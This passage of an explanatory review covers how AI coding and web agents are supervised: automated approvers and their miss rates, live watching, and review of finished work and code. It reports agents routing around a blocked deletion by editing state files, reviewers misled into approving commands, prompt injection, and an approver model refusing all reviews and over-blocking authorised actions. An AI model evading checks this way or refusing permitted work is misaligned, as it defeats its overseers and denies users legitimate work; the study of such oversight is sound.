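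Both designs leave some actions unchecked. Auto-review never examines what Codex does inside the sandbox, which can include deleting the user's project files. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that a model hiding its intentions could act there, or write a request that looks harmless. In OpenAI's tests, attackers misled the reviewer into approving commands it should have refused.

### Why an independent test found 81% misses

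*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), an independent test published in April, reports the worst result for auto mode. The researchers wrote 128 requests for routine technical tasks, such as cancelling computing jobs, restarting services and deleting old files or branches. Each request made the user's aim clear but left the exact targets or the risks unclear. An answer key listed what the agent was allowed to change. Claude Code made 253 changes, and auto mode let through 81.0% of those the key did not allow (95% range 73.8% to 87.4%).

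One reason is that many actions never reached the approver. Of the 253 changes, 93 were edits to files in the project folder, which auto mode allows without a check. When the usual command for deleting old files wasn't available, agents often achieved the same effect by editing the files that recorded the system's state. On those clean-up tasks, auto mode missed 92.9% of the actions that went too far.

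The approver also performed badly on the 160 actions it did judge. It blocked 29.7% of the out-of-scope actions and 31.9% of the permitted ones, so its decisions gave almost no indication of which actions were allowed.

The approving model appears to have made mistakes mainly because nobody had told it the rules. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, repeated the test in November with newer versions of Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. In one task, a user asked the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of ticket numbers but did not say whose. The answer key allowed it to delete only the user's own files. The agent proposed deleting another person's files, and the approver agreed.

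Of 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared in neither the user's request nor the results of earlier commands. Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request, stating which environment, owner and part of the system the agent could touch. They had the approvers judge the same recorded actions again:

| Product | Misses, original request | Misses, rule stated | False alarms, original request | False alarms, rule stated |
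|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20% to 26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Both kinds of error fell, which would not happen if the approver had only become stricter or more lenient. The percentages for Claude Code are uncertain because they come from only 24 out-of-scope actions. Its approver missed 13 of these, or 54%, in the original run. When Yang and colleagues submitted the same actions twice more, it missed 10 and then 16. A user can therefore get different decisions on the same command.

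These results help reconcile the 17% and 81% figures. Anthropic's 52 actions came from sessions where someone had recognised that the agent had gone too far. The ambiguous tasks tested whether the approver could infer limits that the user hadn't stated. A person who didn't know the rules would also have struggled, though the user who wrote the request might have recognised a colleague's files. Neither test measures the miss rate for typical work, which depends on how often people leave something important out of their requests.

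Using more capable models from the same companies as approvers did not solve the problem. Codex's approver missed 82 of 84 out-of-scope actions, up from 77, and Qwen Code's missed 26 of 35, up from 25. Claude Code's misses fell from ten to one with Claude Opus 5.5, but only because the model refused to complete any of the second-stage reviews, and Claude Code blocks an action when the review gives no answer. It also wrongly blocked 134 of a separate set of 224 authorised actions, up from 23.

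The November test is also relevant to the decision to withhold command results. In a common test across ten model set-ups, misses rose from 58% to 62% when results were added to the original requests. Once the requests stated the rules, adding results cut misses from 9% to 2%. The effect was largest for cancelling jobs by number, where misses fell from 60% to 4%, because the number alone doesn't show who owns the job. Anthropic's own test added results and the agent's explanations together, so it doesn't show whether results alone would make its approver worse. An approver that reads results would still face more risk from prompt injection.

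An approver may not apply the rules even when they are clear. Codex's approver rates both how well the user authorised an action and how much harm it could do. In one run with the rules stated, it rated 30 out-of-scope actions as poorly authorised but only medium in risk, and approved 16 of them. Its reasons usually mentioned that the action was small or reversible. Such reasoning may be sensible when a user's wishes are unclear, but here the user had explicitly ruled the actions out.

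Stating the rules helped the agents even more than the approvers. In the original runs, 13 of Claude Code's tasks, 54 of Codex's and 24 of Qwen Code's ended with changes that went beyond the answer key. When all three products repeated the 128 tasks with the extra sentence, none proposed an out-of-scope action. Yang and colleagues wrote the added sentences from the answer key, so the sentences were complete and correct. Real users will sometimes forget a rule or get one wrong, and the researchers did not measure how much work it takes to write good rules.

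The agent could also find a missing rule by asking the user, but according to Anthropic, auto mode encourages it to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions. This reduces interruptions, but on ambiguous tasks it discourages the step most likely to reveal what the user meant.

### When a refusal is also a mistake

A guardrail with a high block rate can also be refusing actions it should allow. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) tested eight AI guardrails that approve or refuse actions, though not auto mode. In each of its 50 scenarios, the action stayed the same and only the permission changed. For instance, a refund might be allowed while an employee had authority to issue it, and forbidden after the company withdrew that authority. Two versions of each scenario were lawful and two were not, so a guardrail that refused everything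 would get half of them wrong.

Two of the guardrails judged all 160 test cases correctly, but others made many mistakes. When one small model had to give a detailed structured answer, it stopped all 80 forbidden actions but let through only ten of the 80 lawful ones. Most of its replies were in the wrong format, so the system blocked those actions by default. After Jing and colleagues forced the model to use the correct format, it let through 71 of the lawful actions and still stopped every forbidden one in that run.

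Both versions would have received a perfect score if only blocked attacks were counted. Auto mode also blocks an action when the approver gives no usable answer. This precaution is reasonable, but tests of auto mode should separate blocks caused by such failures from correct refusals, as Yang and colleagues did with Claude Opus 5.5.

Adding another approver has drawbacks too. On 1,215 requests taken from existing access-control systems, the best single model wrongly approved one and wrongly refused ten. Requiring a second model to agree removed that wrong approval but blocked 171 lawful requests that the first model had allowed, more than a fifth of all the lawful requests in the test. Jing and colleagues warn that users who keep getting mistaken refusals may turn the guardrail off or grant broader permissions.

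### Current defaults and what still needs a person

Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of Anthropic's plans on August 14, 2026. It is now the default on every plan for people using current versions in a terminal or VS Code. Claude Sonnet 5 is normally the approver. Organisations with Anthropic's settings for protected health data still start in manual mode. Sessions run from a script also start in manual mode unless someone chooses another mode. Users who had already set a different default keep it unless they agree to switch.

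In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most of its other Claude apps on three plans. Its August test data cover only Claude Code, so they are weaker evidence for agents that handle email or office files. As of May 2026, the user was still the default reviewer in OpenAI's Codex, and Auto-review was optional.

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. A person responsible for a live system often has information that the approving model lacks, such as which database customers are using or whose jobs are running. Human review is more useful in these cases, provided the reviewer has time to compare the proposed action with what they know. Anthropic's August experiment gives little reason to think that another hurried human approval would help.

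Users can keep a human check on some actions without approving every one. In Claude Code, an "ask" rule prompts the user for permission before a chosen type of command, even in auto mode, and a "deny" rule blocks it in every mode. Typing "don't deploy until I've reviewed it" also tells the approving model to block deployments. However, Anthropic warns that this instruction can disappear when Claude Code condenses a long conversation, so a user who needs a firm guarantee should write a deny rule. Even rules can miss an operation if the agent writes the command in a different form, because they match the command as written.

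## Four ways to supervise a web agent while it works

Permission prompts and automatic approvers judge one action at a time. A person who supervises a whole run can also agree on a plan before the agent starts, follow the work on screen, and step in when something looks wrong. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four strategies in an experiment where 48 people supervised a computer-use agent on live websites. It examined how often the agent did something problematic, how often people managed to correct a problem they could see, and how they felt about each strategy.

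### Who decides, and how closely they follow

The strategies differ in delegation structure, which is how the person and the agent divide the work and decisions, and in engagement level, which is how closely the person takes part while the agent is running.

Suppose someone wants an agent to book a train ticket for less than $100. They could settle the site, the fare and the extras with the agent beforehand, or decide each of these when it comes up. In both cases they could follow every click or do something else until the agent needs them. This table gives simple examples of how the two dimensions can combine, rather than the conditions of the experiment:

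| | Person follows closely | Person steps in when asked |
|---|---|---|
| Plan agreed first | Approves the plan, then watches the agent carry it out | Approves the plan, then leaves until the agent has a question |
| Decisions made along the way | Approves every click | Approves only major steps, such as the payment |

Suppose the booking page has a pre-ticked box that adds travel insurance. A plan that rules out extras makes the agent less likely to buy it. If the plan doesn't mention extras, someone watching has to spot the box before the agent moves on. Someone approving individual clicks might be asked only about clicking "Continue", which looks harmless.

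People also seem to respond more to plans than to permission prompts. Claude Code users reject plans far more often, though a plan contains more choices to object to.

### Fewer problems, but not equally better corrections

Chen and colleagues found that the choice of strategy more reliably affected how many problematic actions people faced than whether they could correct them. Agents took fewer problematic actions under the plan-based strategies, but people's success at intervening when one occurred did not improve as much.

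The two effects combine in a simple formula. If *E* is the number of problematic actions that people can see, and *C* is the share they correct, the number left uncorrected is:

$$U = E(1 - C)$$

Suppose a web agent's work has 40 visible problems and people correct half of them, leaving 20. If a plan halves the number of problems to 20 and people still correct half, ten remain. Raising the correction rate to 75% without a plan would also leave ten. Prevention is better when an action is hard to reverse, because a correction may come too late, such as after the agent has sent an email.

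The formula leaves out problems that never show up on the screen. If only half of all problems are visible and people correct half of those, they correct a quarter of the total.

A plan could also lower the correction rate without making anyone less careful. Suppose 20 of the 40 problems are easy to spot and people correct 80% of them, while the other 20 are subtle and people correct 20%. The overall rate is 50%. If a plan prevents 15 of the easy problems, people correct four of the five easy ones left and four of the 20 subtle ones. The correction rate falls to 32%, which looks like harm, but the number of uncorrected problems also falls, from 20 to 17.

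Another possible explanation is that people who have approved a plan feel they have already dealt with the risk, as may have happened in Yan's experiment with standing permission rules. An experiment could distinguish between the two explanations by inserting the same problematic action at the same point under every strategy, much as Anthropic did with its substituted command.

Live websites make the experiment more realistic but harder to control. Pages change and the agent may take a different route each time, so two people given the same task can face different problems. A more capable agent might make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones might be harder to notice. The direction of the result should therefore apply to other agents more reliably than the exact rates.

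The sample is also small for comparing four strategies. Even if all 48 people contributed one result to a strategy, a success rate of 50% would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, or about 28 points with 12 people. Correction rates are even harder to estimate, because their precision depends on how many problems occur. If a good plan leaves only ten visible problems and people correct five, the true rate could plausibly be from 24% to 76%. An experiment of this size can detect a large drop in problematic actions but may miss a moderate change in people's ability to correct them.

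The finding about plans fits what developers report doing. The 17 experienced developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* did much of their supervision before anything went wrong, by setting limits and planning with the agent. The interviews didn't measure how many errors this prevented, but they suggest that planning is already part of ordinary work with agents.

No strategy was rated best on every subjective measure in the experiment by Chen and colleagues. The clearest differences were in trust, and they depended on the context. A company therefore may not find one strategy that its staff prefer for every job. Trust is also a poor substitute for a correction rate, since people can trust an agent whose mistakes they don't notice.

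### Recognising the moment to intervene

The study's qualitative findings help explain why controls alone did not have a larger effect. Whether people intervened depended partly on whether they could recognise when a risky moment needed their judgment, since someone who thinks everything is going well has no reason to pause the agent.

Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, divide effective supervision into knowledge, observation, control and timely intervention. For the train ticket, the person has to know that they don't need insurance, see the ticked box, have a way to stop the agent, and use it before the payment goes through. If each condition has an 80% chance of being met once the earlier ones are, the person stops the agent in time only 41% of the time. Making the stop control perfect would raise that to 51%. Products that improve only the controls can therefore leave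 most of these failures unprevented.

People also decide how closely to watch before they know what the agent will do. In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 26.2% of practitioners said they watched which files the agent read, while 40.2% let it run with little monitoring. In interviews, they said they watched less as they grew more confident in the agent, and adjusted their attention to the risk and difficulty of the task. This is a sensible way to save effort, but it works badly when a routine task contains a hidden danger. For example, rebuilding a test folder probably looked routine to the developer who lost 48,000 files.

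*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) found that human supervision helped agents avoid manipulative web designs, which push people towards choices they would not otherwise make. But supervisors had to divide their attention between the website and the agent, so they missed some of the agent's actions.

There is also evidence that involving a person improves the work itself. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) cites studies of three systems, including Microsoft's Magentic-UI, in which people and agents together outperformed agents working alone. But the people may have helped mainly by supplying preferences or missing facts, so the better performance doesn't show that they caught dangerous actions. Zhu and Cai recommend measuring detection, the quality of interventions, time, mental effort and recovery separately, which would show what the person contributed.

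### Too long to watch, too short to leave

Live supervision assumes that somebody is watching. In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) studied what people do during "micro-waits", the several seconds to few minutes an agent takes to finish a turn. They first interviewed 12 daily users of agents at a large technology company. Ten said they often watched the agent for errors or wrong assumptions, and one had stopped a run after seeing the agent look in the wrong folder. But 11 also switched to other work while waiting, and seven mentioned using their phones or social media.

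Neither option worked well. People who stayed often felt they were wasting time, and most found the trace (the running record of the agent's steps and reasons) hard to understand. One said, "I don't know what it's doing." Another regularly missed the end of a run despite watching for it. People who left lost track of what the agent had done, and had to keep checking whether it had finished or needed them. Pu and colleagues describe this as two monitoring jobs at once, unlike an ordinary interruption, where a person puts one task aside and picks it up later.

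Not knowing how long a wait will last makes this worse. One user said a task could take five seconds or an hour. The researchers had a language model predict how long each wait would last from the prompt and other early information, but its predictions were too inaccurate to use and tended to overestimate the wait.

They then tested a possible remedy called Sidecar, a side chat that follows the agent's work and lets the user ask about it without interrupting. It also lists choices the agent made on its own, such as how a program should process audio. Sixteen people each did one 15-minute task with Sidecar and one without. Eight made short videos and eight built small web programs.

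| | Without Sidecar | With Sidecar |
|---|---|---|
| Median wait | 76 seconds | 72 seconds |
| Waits in which the person left the agent's tab | 26 of 56 | 7 of 63 |
| Share of waiting time spent on other browser tabs | 35% | 13% |
| Feeling that attention was fragmented, out of 7 | 6 | 3 |
| Involvement in what the AI was doing, out of 7 | 3.5 | 5 |
| Mental demand, out of 7 | 2.5 | 5 |

If a harmful action is equally likely at any point in the wait, someone who spends 35% of the time on other tabs can see at most 65% of such actions as they happen. If they recognise half of those, they can stop only about a third of all harmful actions. The true maximum could be lower, because the 35% doesn't include time in other programs, and one participant stayed on the tab while using a phone. But nobody in this study had a bank account or live database at stake, and people might watch more closely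 if they did.

Watching the whole time also costs money, about $1.27 for a 76-second wait at $60 an hour. If an unnoticed failure costs $200 and the watcher can stop half of all failures, watching is worth the money only if more than about 1.3% of runs would otherwise fail. A person may reasonably watch an unreliable agent and leave a reliable one alone, even though the reliable agent's rare failures will then go unnoticed.

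Sidecar helped some participants intervene sooner. While the agent was still working, six noticed decisions they didn't want, and one said that without Sidecar, they didn't understand what the agent was building until they saw the result. However, the researchers did not insert harmful actions and count how many of them participants caught, so the study measures attention much better than it measures how well Sidecar protects users. Many participants also paid more attention to Sidecar than to the agent's code, so they could easily miss a problem that Sidecar failed to list.

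The extra mental demand matters for the same reason. Participants had to work to interpret the suggestions and relate them to the main task, and several found it tiring when suggestions were too far ahead. Five said they were engaged partly because the tool was new. The sixteen employees used it for only a quarter of an hour, so the study can't show whether people would still read its suggestions after several months, when approval fatigue has had time to develop.

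Users need a different kind of help during longer runs, because they can reasonably leave while the agent works. *Sidekick* (2026) distinguishes foreground use, where a person monitors the agent, from background use, where the person does something else. Its system gave returning users summaries that used more than text, and these reduced errors more than the comparison systems did. Such a summary can help someone resume the work or correct the next step, but it can't stop a payment the agent has already made.

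### What became of OpenAI's watch mode

OpenAI dealt with users' wandering attention by pausing the agent until they came back. OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (January 2025) announced a "watch mode" that required close supervision on particularly sensitive sites, such as email and financial services. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (July 2025) explains how it worked in Operator's successor. From the moment the agent used its visual browser in a sensitive context until the end of the run, it would pause whenever the user became inactive or left the conversation.

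The pause kept the agent from working in a bank account while its user was away. But the software could check only whether the user was present and active, and someone can keep a page open without following what happens on it. Delegating a task also saved much less time in watch mode, because the user had to sit through the whole run.

OpenAI kept a similar rule in its Atlas browser. According to *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas*, the agent would pause on certain sensitive sites, such as those of financial institutions, to make sure the user was watching. Willison complained in October 2025 that Atlas's main defence against prompt injection seemed to be a user who watched carefully all the time. That is a lot to expect of a person, especially when the hostile instructions may be invisible on the page.

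OpenAI has since moved towards agents that work in the background. Its *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* announced that Atlas would stop working on August 9, 2026 and that its agent features would move to ChatGPT and Codex. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes a newer agent that keeps working after the user closes the computer or turns off the phone. It pauses when it needs information, a sign-in or confirmation of an action that could be hard to reverse. By default it also asks before visiting a new website, but users can have ChatGPT review the addresses and ask only about those that seem unsafe.

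Watch mode is still listed on the help page for OpenAI's older product, *ChatGPT agent*, but not in the cloud browser's instructions. OpenAI therefore seems to have replaced compulsory watching with pauses at chosen moments in the newer product, though it may have kept compulsory watching in the older one.

This change suits people who won't watch for long, but it depends on the agent recognising when to ask. In OpenAI's July 2025 tests, ChatGPT agent asked for confirmation before 91.0% of the actions that called for it, which OpenAI considered an underestimate. For financial transactions, high-stakes messages and changes to permissions, the rate was between 99.9% and 100%. These figures come from a model more than a year old and don't measure how carefully people read the requests.

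## Checking finished work: errors that look fine

A person can check an agent's finished work without approving each step or watching the run. This takes one block of attention per task instead of hundreds of interruptions, and the reviewer can choose when to do it. But the work looks complete, and the reviewer has to find any mistakes without knowing where to look. Two sets of experiments from 2026 measured how well people find them, one in a web agent's answers and the other in code.

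### Reviewing a web agent's answers

Magentic-UI is an experimental program from Microsoft Research for supervising a computer-use agent. One panel holds the trace, which lists the request, the plan, each action and a summary of each group of actions. The other panel shows the live browser and stores screenshots, which the user can open from the matching line of the trace. Users can edit the plan, take over the browser and run several tasks at once, and the agent must get approval for any action that can't be undone. The agent finishes by giving its answer and a summary of how it reached that answer.

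The three studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, published in February 2026, tested how well people find errors with this kind of display. Each had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who already knew something about agents. In the first study they ran three tasks at the same time:

| Task | Completed attempts | Wrong results | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
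| Put a Hawaiian pizza in a restaurant's online cart | 9 | 1 | The log listed three items, but the cart held two |
| Save all the tuna appetisers on a recipe site to a file | 10 | 5 | The agent usually didn't scroll through the appetiser section |
| Work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes | 12 | 10 | The agent most often guessed the child's ticket price |

The person and the agent share responsibility for these failures, because participants could change the plan or try again. In the pizza case, the participant had read the log and believed it. In six of the aquarium runs, the agent could not find the child's price and estimated one. Three of the six participants noticed, but none reached the right answer. Another participant saw that the agent wasn't using the official website, said this defeated the point, and decided to trust it anyway.

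Most participants found the trace too long and repetitive, so the researchers tried three shorter displays. The Flowchart showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows. The Citation display explained the answer in a short text, with underlined phrases that opened the supporting screenshots. The Specification listed the requirements for the answer, with a tick beside each one the agent had met, followed by the agent's assumptions. Participants looked at finished tasks and judged whether each answer was correct.

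| Display | Wrong answers recognised | Right answers recognised | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6 min 31 s |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6 min 30 s |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8 min 45 s |

The ranking is only suggestive. Each display had its own three tasks, so one set may have contained easier errors. The counts are also small, since 39% and 65% correspond to 9 and 15 correct judgments out of 23.

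### Why a reasonable process misleads

When participants accepted a wrong answer, their most common justification was that the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote that the steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct". People caught the fewest errors with the Flowchart, which emphasized the process most.

A wrong answer often comes from a sensible process. To compare aquarium passes with daily tickets, anyone would look up both prices, multiply the daily total by the number of visits, and subtract. An agent that guesses the child's price goes through much the same steps as one that finds it, so a reviewer who checks only the steps is unlikely to notice the guess.

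Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how little this check is worth:

$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{passes}) = \frac{P(\text{right}) \cdot a}{P(\text{right}) \cdot a + P(\text{wrong}) \cdot b}$$

Here *a* is the share of right answers that pass the check and *b* is the share of wrong answers that pass it. As an invented example, suppose 80% of an agent's answers are right, and the process looks reasonable for 95% of right answers and 85% of wrong ones. Seeing a reasonable process then raises the chance that the answer is right from 80% to only about 82%. If the reviewer instead opens the page where the child's price should be, and 95% of right answers but only 20% of wrong ones pass that check, the chance rises to 95%. The difference between the two results comes entirely from the lower *b*.

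Reviewers can't ignore the agent's process, though. Participants also used it to catch errors, such as a missing step, and several felt lost when the Specification separated the facts from the order in which the agent had found them. But a trace shows only the path the agent took. One participant pointed out that citations lead reviewers along the same path, making it hard to notice a better source the agent never opened.

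### A faster display that raised false confidence

For the third study, the researchers combined the full trace with the Specification. Reviewers could click a requirement or an assumption to go to the relevant text and screenshot, and an icon showed whether the agent had met the requirement, contradicted it or found too little information. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished tasks, four with this display and four with one resembling the original. Half of the agent's answers were wrong.

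| | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 73% | 77% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time when the person caught the error | 271 s | 230 s |
| Average confidence when the person missed it, out of 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The counts in the second and third rows follow from the published averages. By these counts, people caught no additional errors with the new display, and the small rise in accuracy came entirely from two fewer false alarms. When people caught an error, they took about 15% less time with the new display, but with so few participants this could be chance. The rise in confidence among people who missed an error is barely large enough to be unlikely by chance.

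The ticks may have contributed to the false confidence. The researchers wrote the annotations by hand and based them on the agent's account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met still got a green tick. The reviewer then saw the same mistake twice, once in the trace and once in what looked like an independent check.

Participants could use the browser freely, and many redid the task themselves. Several said they wouldn't go to that trouble in everyday life, especially for unimportant tasks, so people at work may well miss more than 11 in 24. Each task also had one correct answer, whereas people in the first study changed their minds about what they wanted as they worked. One noticed that the agent had found only five of six recipes and decided that this was good enough.

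### Code that passes its checks

Programmers have a tool that the aquarium visitors lacked: they can run the agent's work and see what happens. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested whether this helps them find silent defects, which are errors in finished work that pass the visible checks. Thirty-six people who could program in Python each completed six short tasks with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. Each round contained one task of each kind:

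| Condition | The agent's code | Automatic checks |
|---|---|---|
| No defect | Correct | Pass |
| Silent defect | Wrong | Pass |
| Visible failure | Wrong | Fail, with a comment pointing out the problem |

Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. The code had to pass the automatic checks before they could hand it in, but the instructions included a warning that these checks covered only basic functionality.

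In the first round, participants found and fixed the silent defect in 10 of 36 tasks (27.8%). After seeing how their first three solutions had actually performed, they fixed 18 of 35 (51.4%) in the second round, which still left nearly half of the defects unfixed.

People who missed a defect were usually confident in their work. Of the 43 failures with a confidence rating, 34 (79%) were rated 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence on these tasks fell only slightly after the first-round results, from 4.17 to 4.09. People's ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative. The 16 people who caught one silent defect and missed the other rated their thoroughness an average of 0.93 points higher on the task where they caught it. These ratings are useful only for comparing tasks done by the same person, because people use the scale differently.

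### One defect, step by step

In one task, the agent had to write a function that adds up what each member of a gym owes. Approved charges count towards the total, refunds reduce it, and cancelled charges have no effect. The flawed version treated refunds like cancellations and ignored them. With some invented amounts, it behaves like this:

| Test | Correct total | Flawed code's total |
|---|---|---|
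| A $40 charge | $40 | $40 |
| A $40 charge and a cancelled $25 charge | $40 | $40 |
| A $40 charge and a $40 refund | $0 | $40 |

Only the last test exposes the defect. Rerunning the example in the instructions or asking the agent to check its code might not reveal it. Even someone who tested cancellations would see the right total and feel reassured. To find and fix the defect through testing, a person has to think of refunds, work out that the answer should be zero, notice that it isn't, correct the code and test it again. A careful reader could also spot the defect in the code.

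This was the easiest of the six silent defects, and nine of 12 people fixed it. Only one of 12 fixed the hardest, which was in a function that merges overlapping classes in the same room. The code used "less than or equal to" where it needed "less than", so a class ending at 10:00 and another starting at 10:00 became a single class. Average confidence was above 4 out of 5 on both tasks. Because success varied so much between defects, the overall detection rates depend heavily on which ones the researchers chose.

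Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far people got in all 71 silent-defect tasks:

| Stage reached | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Did more than run the required checks | 65 |
| Tested something relevant to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could expose the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

People fixed two more defects by other routes, for a total of 28. The most failures came at the second stage, where people checked, but only in a general way. In 34 of the 43 failures, they never produced evidence that could have exposed the defect. In five others, they had the evidence but didn't see what it meant. Telling people to check more would therefore help little unless it also changed what they checked. In the second round, people were no more likely to do extra checks, but their checks were more often relevant and they were better at recognising a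 wrong result.

On-screen activity was a poor guide to who was checking well. People who fixed a silent defect spent 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 for those who missed it, and they spent more of that time not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. A company that measured supervision by clicks or messages to the agent could easily mistake them for idle.

People who knew Python better fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 16.7%, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Practice at delegating work doesn't seem to teach people how to evaluate it, which is a problem when an agent lets someone produce code they couldn't write themselves.

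### How long a warning lasts

A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came immediately after a visible failure, but one of 11 (9%) when one correct task came in between.

That second figure comes from only six people, and one more success would have doubled it. Overall, participants caught close to 40% of silent defects, whether these came before or after the visible failure in the same round. By the second round everyone had already seen a visible failure, so that comparison can't isolate the effect of a warning either. The result fits what people said in interviews, including one who said an invented citation "snapped me out of it". But a larger study would be needed to confirm that the effect fades so fast.

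If it does fade, agents that rarely fail in obvious ways will get the least careful reviews. The experiment also kept people unusually alert, because two of every three tasks contained a defect and participants knew that the checks were incomplete. The short tasks may have had the opposite effect, since some participants said they checked less because nothing was at stake.

Surveys suggest that checking is uneven outside the laboratory too. In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), a survey of 116 people, only 25.0% said they thoroughly read every line of AI-generated code before running it. The most common check, used by 73.3%, was to run the code and look at the output. All but one had accepted code that later turned out to contain a subtle bug.

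### More code than people can review

At software companies, a colleague usually reviews a code change before it is added to the main project. Because of agents, the number of changes has grown much faster than the number of people available to review them.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that set out in June 2025 to use AI to double its output of pull requests. By April 2026 the average active developer was opening 44.3 a month, up from 21.2. The total number of pull requests had grown by a factor of 3.1 but the number of reviewers by only 1.5, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about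 39% to 21%.

If the volume of pull requests grew 3.1 times while the share with written human comments fell from 39% to 21%, people commented on roughly 1.7 times as many pull requests as before. But the number without such comments roughly quadrupled.

He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change did not rise, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written work with a bug fix than with a new feature. The researchers warn that these measures miss many defects. Developers reverse a change only after somebody notices a problem, and an ignored refund could go unnoticed in a billing system for months.

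Reviewers elsewhere report the same pressure. *Level Up!* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large multinational software company in July and August. The median respondent spent six to ten hours a week on review. Compared with the time before AI-assisted coding, 56% found it harder to keep up with the volume and 22% found it easier. Developers also more often saw overly large changes, subtly incorrect code and authors who could not explain their own work. Forty-seven percent said they more often gave a less thorough review than they wanted to, while 19% said this happened less often. Only 9% of those invited responded, and people struggling with reviews may have been more likely to answer.

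Most respondents thought AI had made their reviews better (78%) and faster (68%). But those who used it for review reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than those who didn't, perhaps because overloaded reviewers are more likely to turn to AI.

The evidence on how long each review takes is mixed:

- *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026) cites records from over 10,000 developers in which review time per pull request rose 91% in teams that used AI heavily.
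- *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-generated code.
- At the company that doubled its output, AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer from first human review to merging, after adjusting for size, author and month, but needed no more rounds.
- In the public projects studied for *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), agents' pull requests merged faster than human ones in every month.

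The faster merging in public projects may partly reflect a lack of review. Agents' pull requests there were less likely to be reviewed, although the gap was narrowing. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) examined 2,019 pull requests from developers who used Claude Code on the public site GitHub. The developers merged 95% of these themselves, and 90% had no approval from anyone else. A missing approval doesn't prove that nobody checked the code, because many of these projects belong to one person, who may have reviewed it carefully before opening the pull request.

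### Would an expert accept the code?

Work that passes tests may not satisfy an expert. In a study published in March, METR (2026) asked four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, to review 296 AI-written changes to three open-source projects. The maintainers also reviewed some human-written changes that the projects had merged, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each change. They accepted only 68% of the human-written changes, so METR divided every acceptance rate by 0.68, which turned a raw rate of 34% into 50%.

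Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the automatic tests. Some of these changes had hidden defects, such as failing to solve the problem or breaking other code, but others were correct and only untidy or inconsistent with the project's style. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is more than a year old, and the agents had no chance to respond to feedback as a human contributor would. METR expects that better instructions could fix many of the problems.

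This result seems to conflict with the public GitHub data, where over 90% of pull requests were merged within a week, but the difference probably comes from who decides. A maintainer can reject a stranger's code for many reasons, while people merging their own code have usually already decided to accept it. When nearly everything gets merged, the merge rate can't show whether the code improved, which also explains why Hua found so little benefit from a better model. When US export controls made Claude Fable 5 unavailable for 19 days in June 2026, its users' merge rate was only 1.4 percentage points lower than when they had access, a difference that could be chance.

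### Is there still a net saving?

Agents save time overall only if they save more on writing than they add in review and repairs. The balance for one piece of work is:

$$\text{Time saved} = (W_h - W_a) - (R_a - R_h) - \Delta e \cdot F$$

*W* is the time spent writing and *R* is the time a colleague spends reviewing, by hand (*h*) or with an agent (*a*). Δ*e* is the increase in the share of changes with an undetected defect, and *F* is the time it takes to find and repair such a defect later.

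Suppose an agent cuts the author's time from 120 minutes to 30, while the colleague's review grows by 91%, from 20 minutes to about 38. The net saving is about 72 minutes. If each undetected defect later takes ten hours to fix, that saving disappears when 12 more changes in every 100 contain one. On a smaller job, where the author's time falls only from 40 minutes to 30, the extra 18 minutes of review outweigh the 10 minutes saved, even without any extra defects. These writing and repair times are invented, and nobody has measured all these quantities together.

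METR ran the best-known experiment on how AI affects a code author's speed, randomly allowing or forbidding AI on tasks that experienced open-source developers had chosen themselves. In early 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI. In a February update, METR (2026) reported that ten of the same developers now took 18% less time with AI (95% interval: 38% less to 9% more), and 47 new recruits took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both estimates are compatible with no effect.

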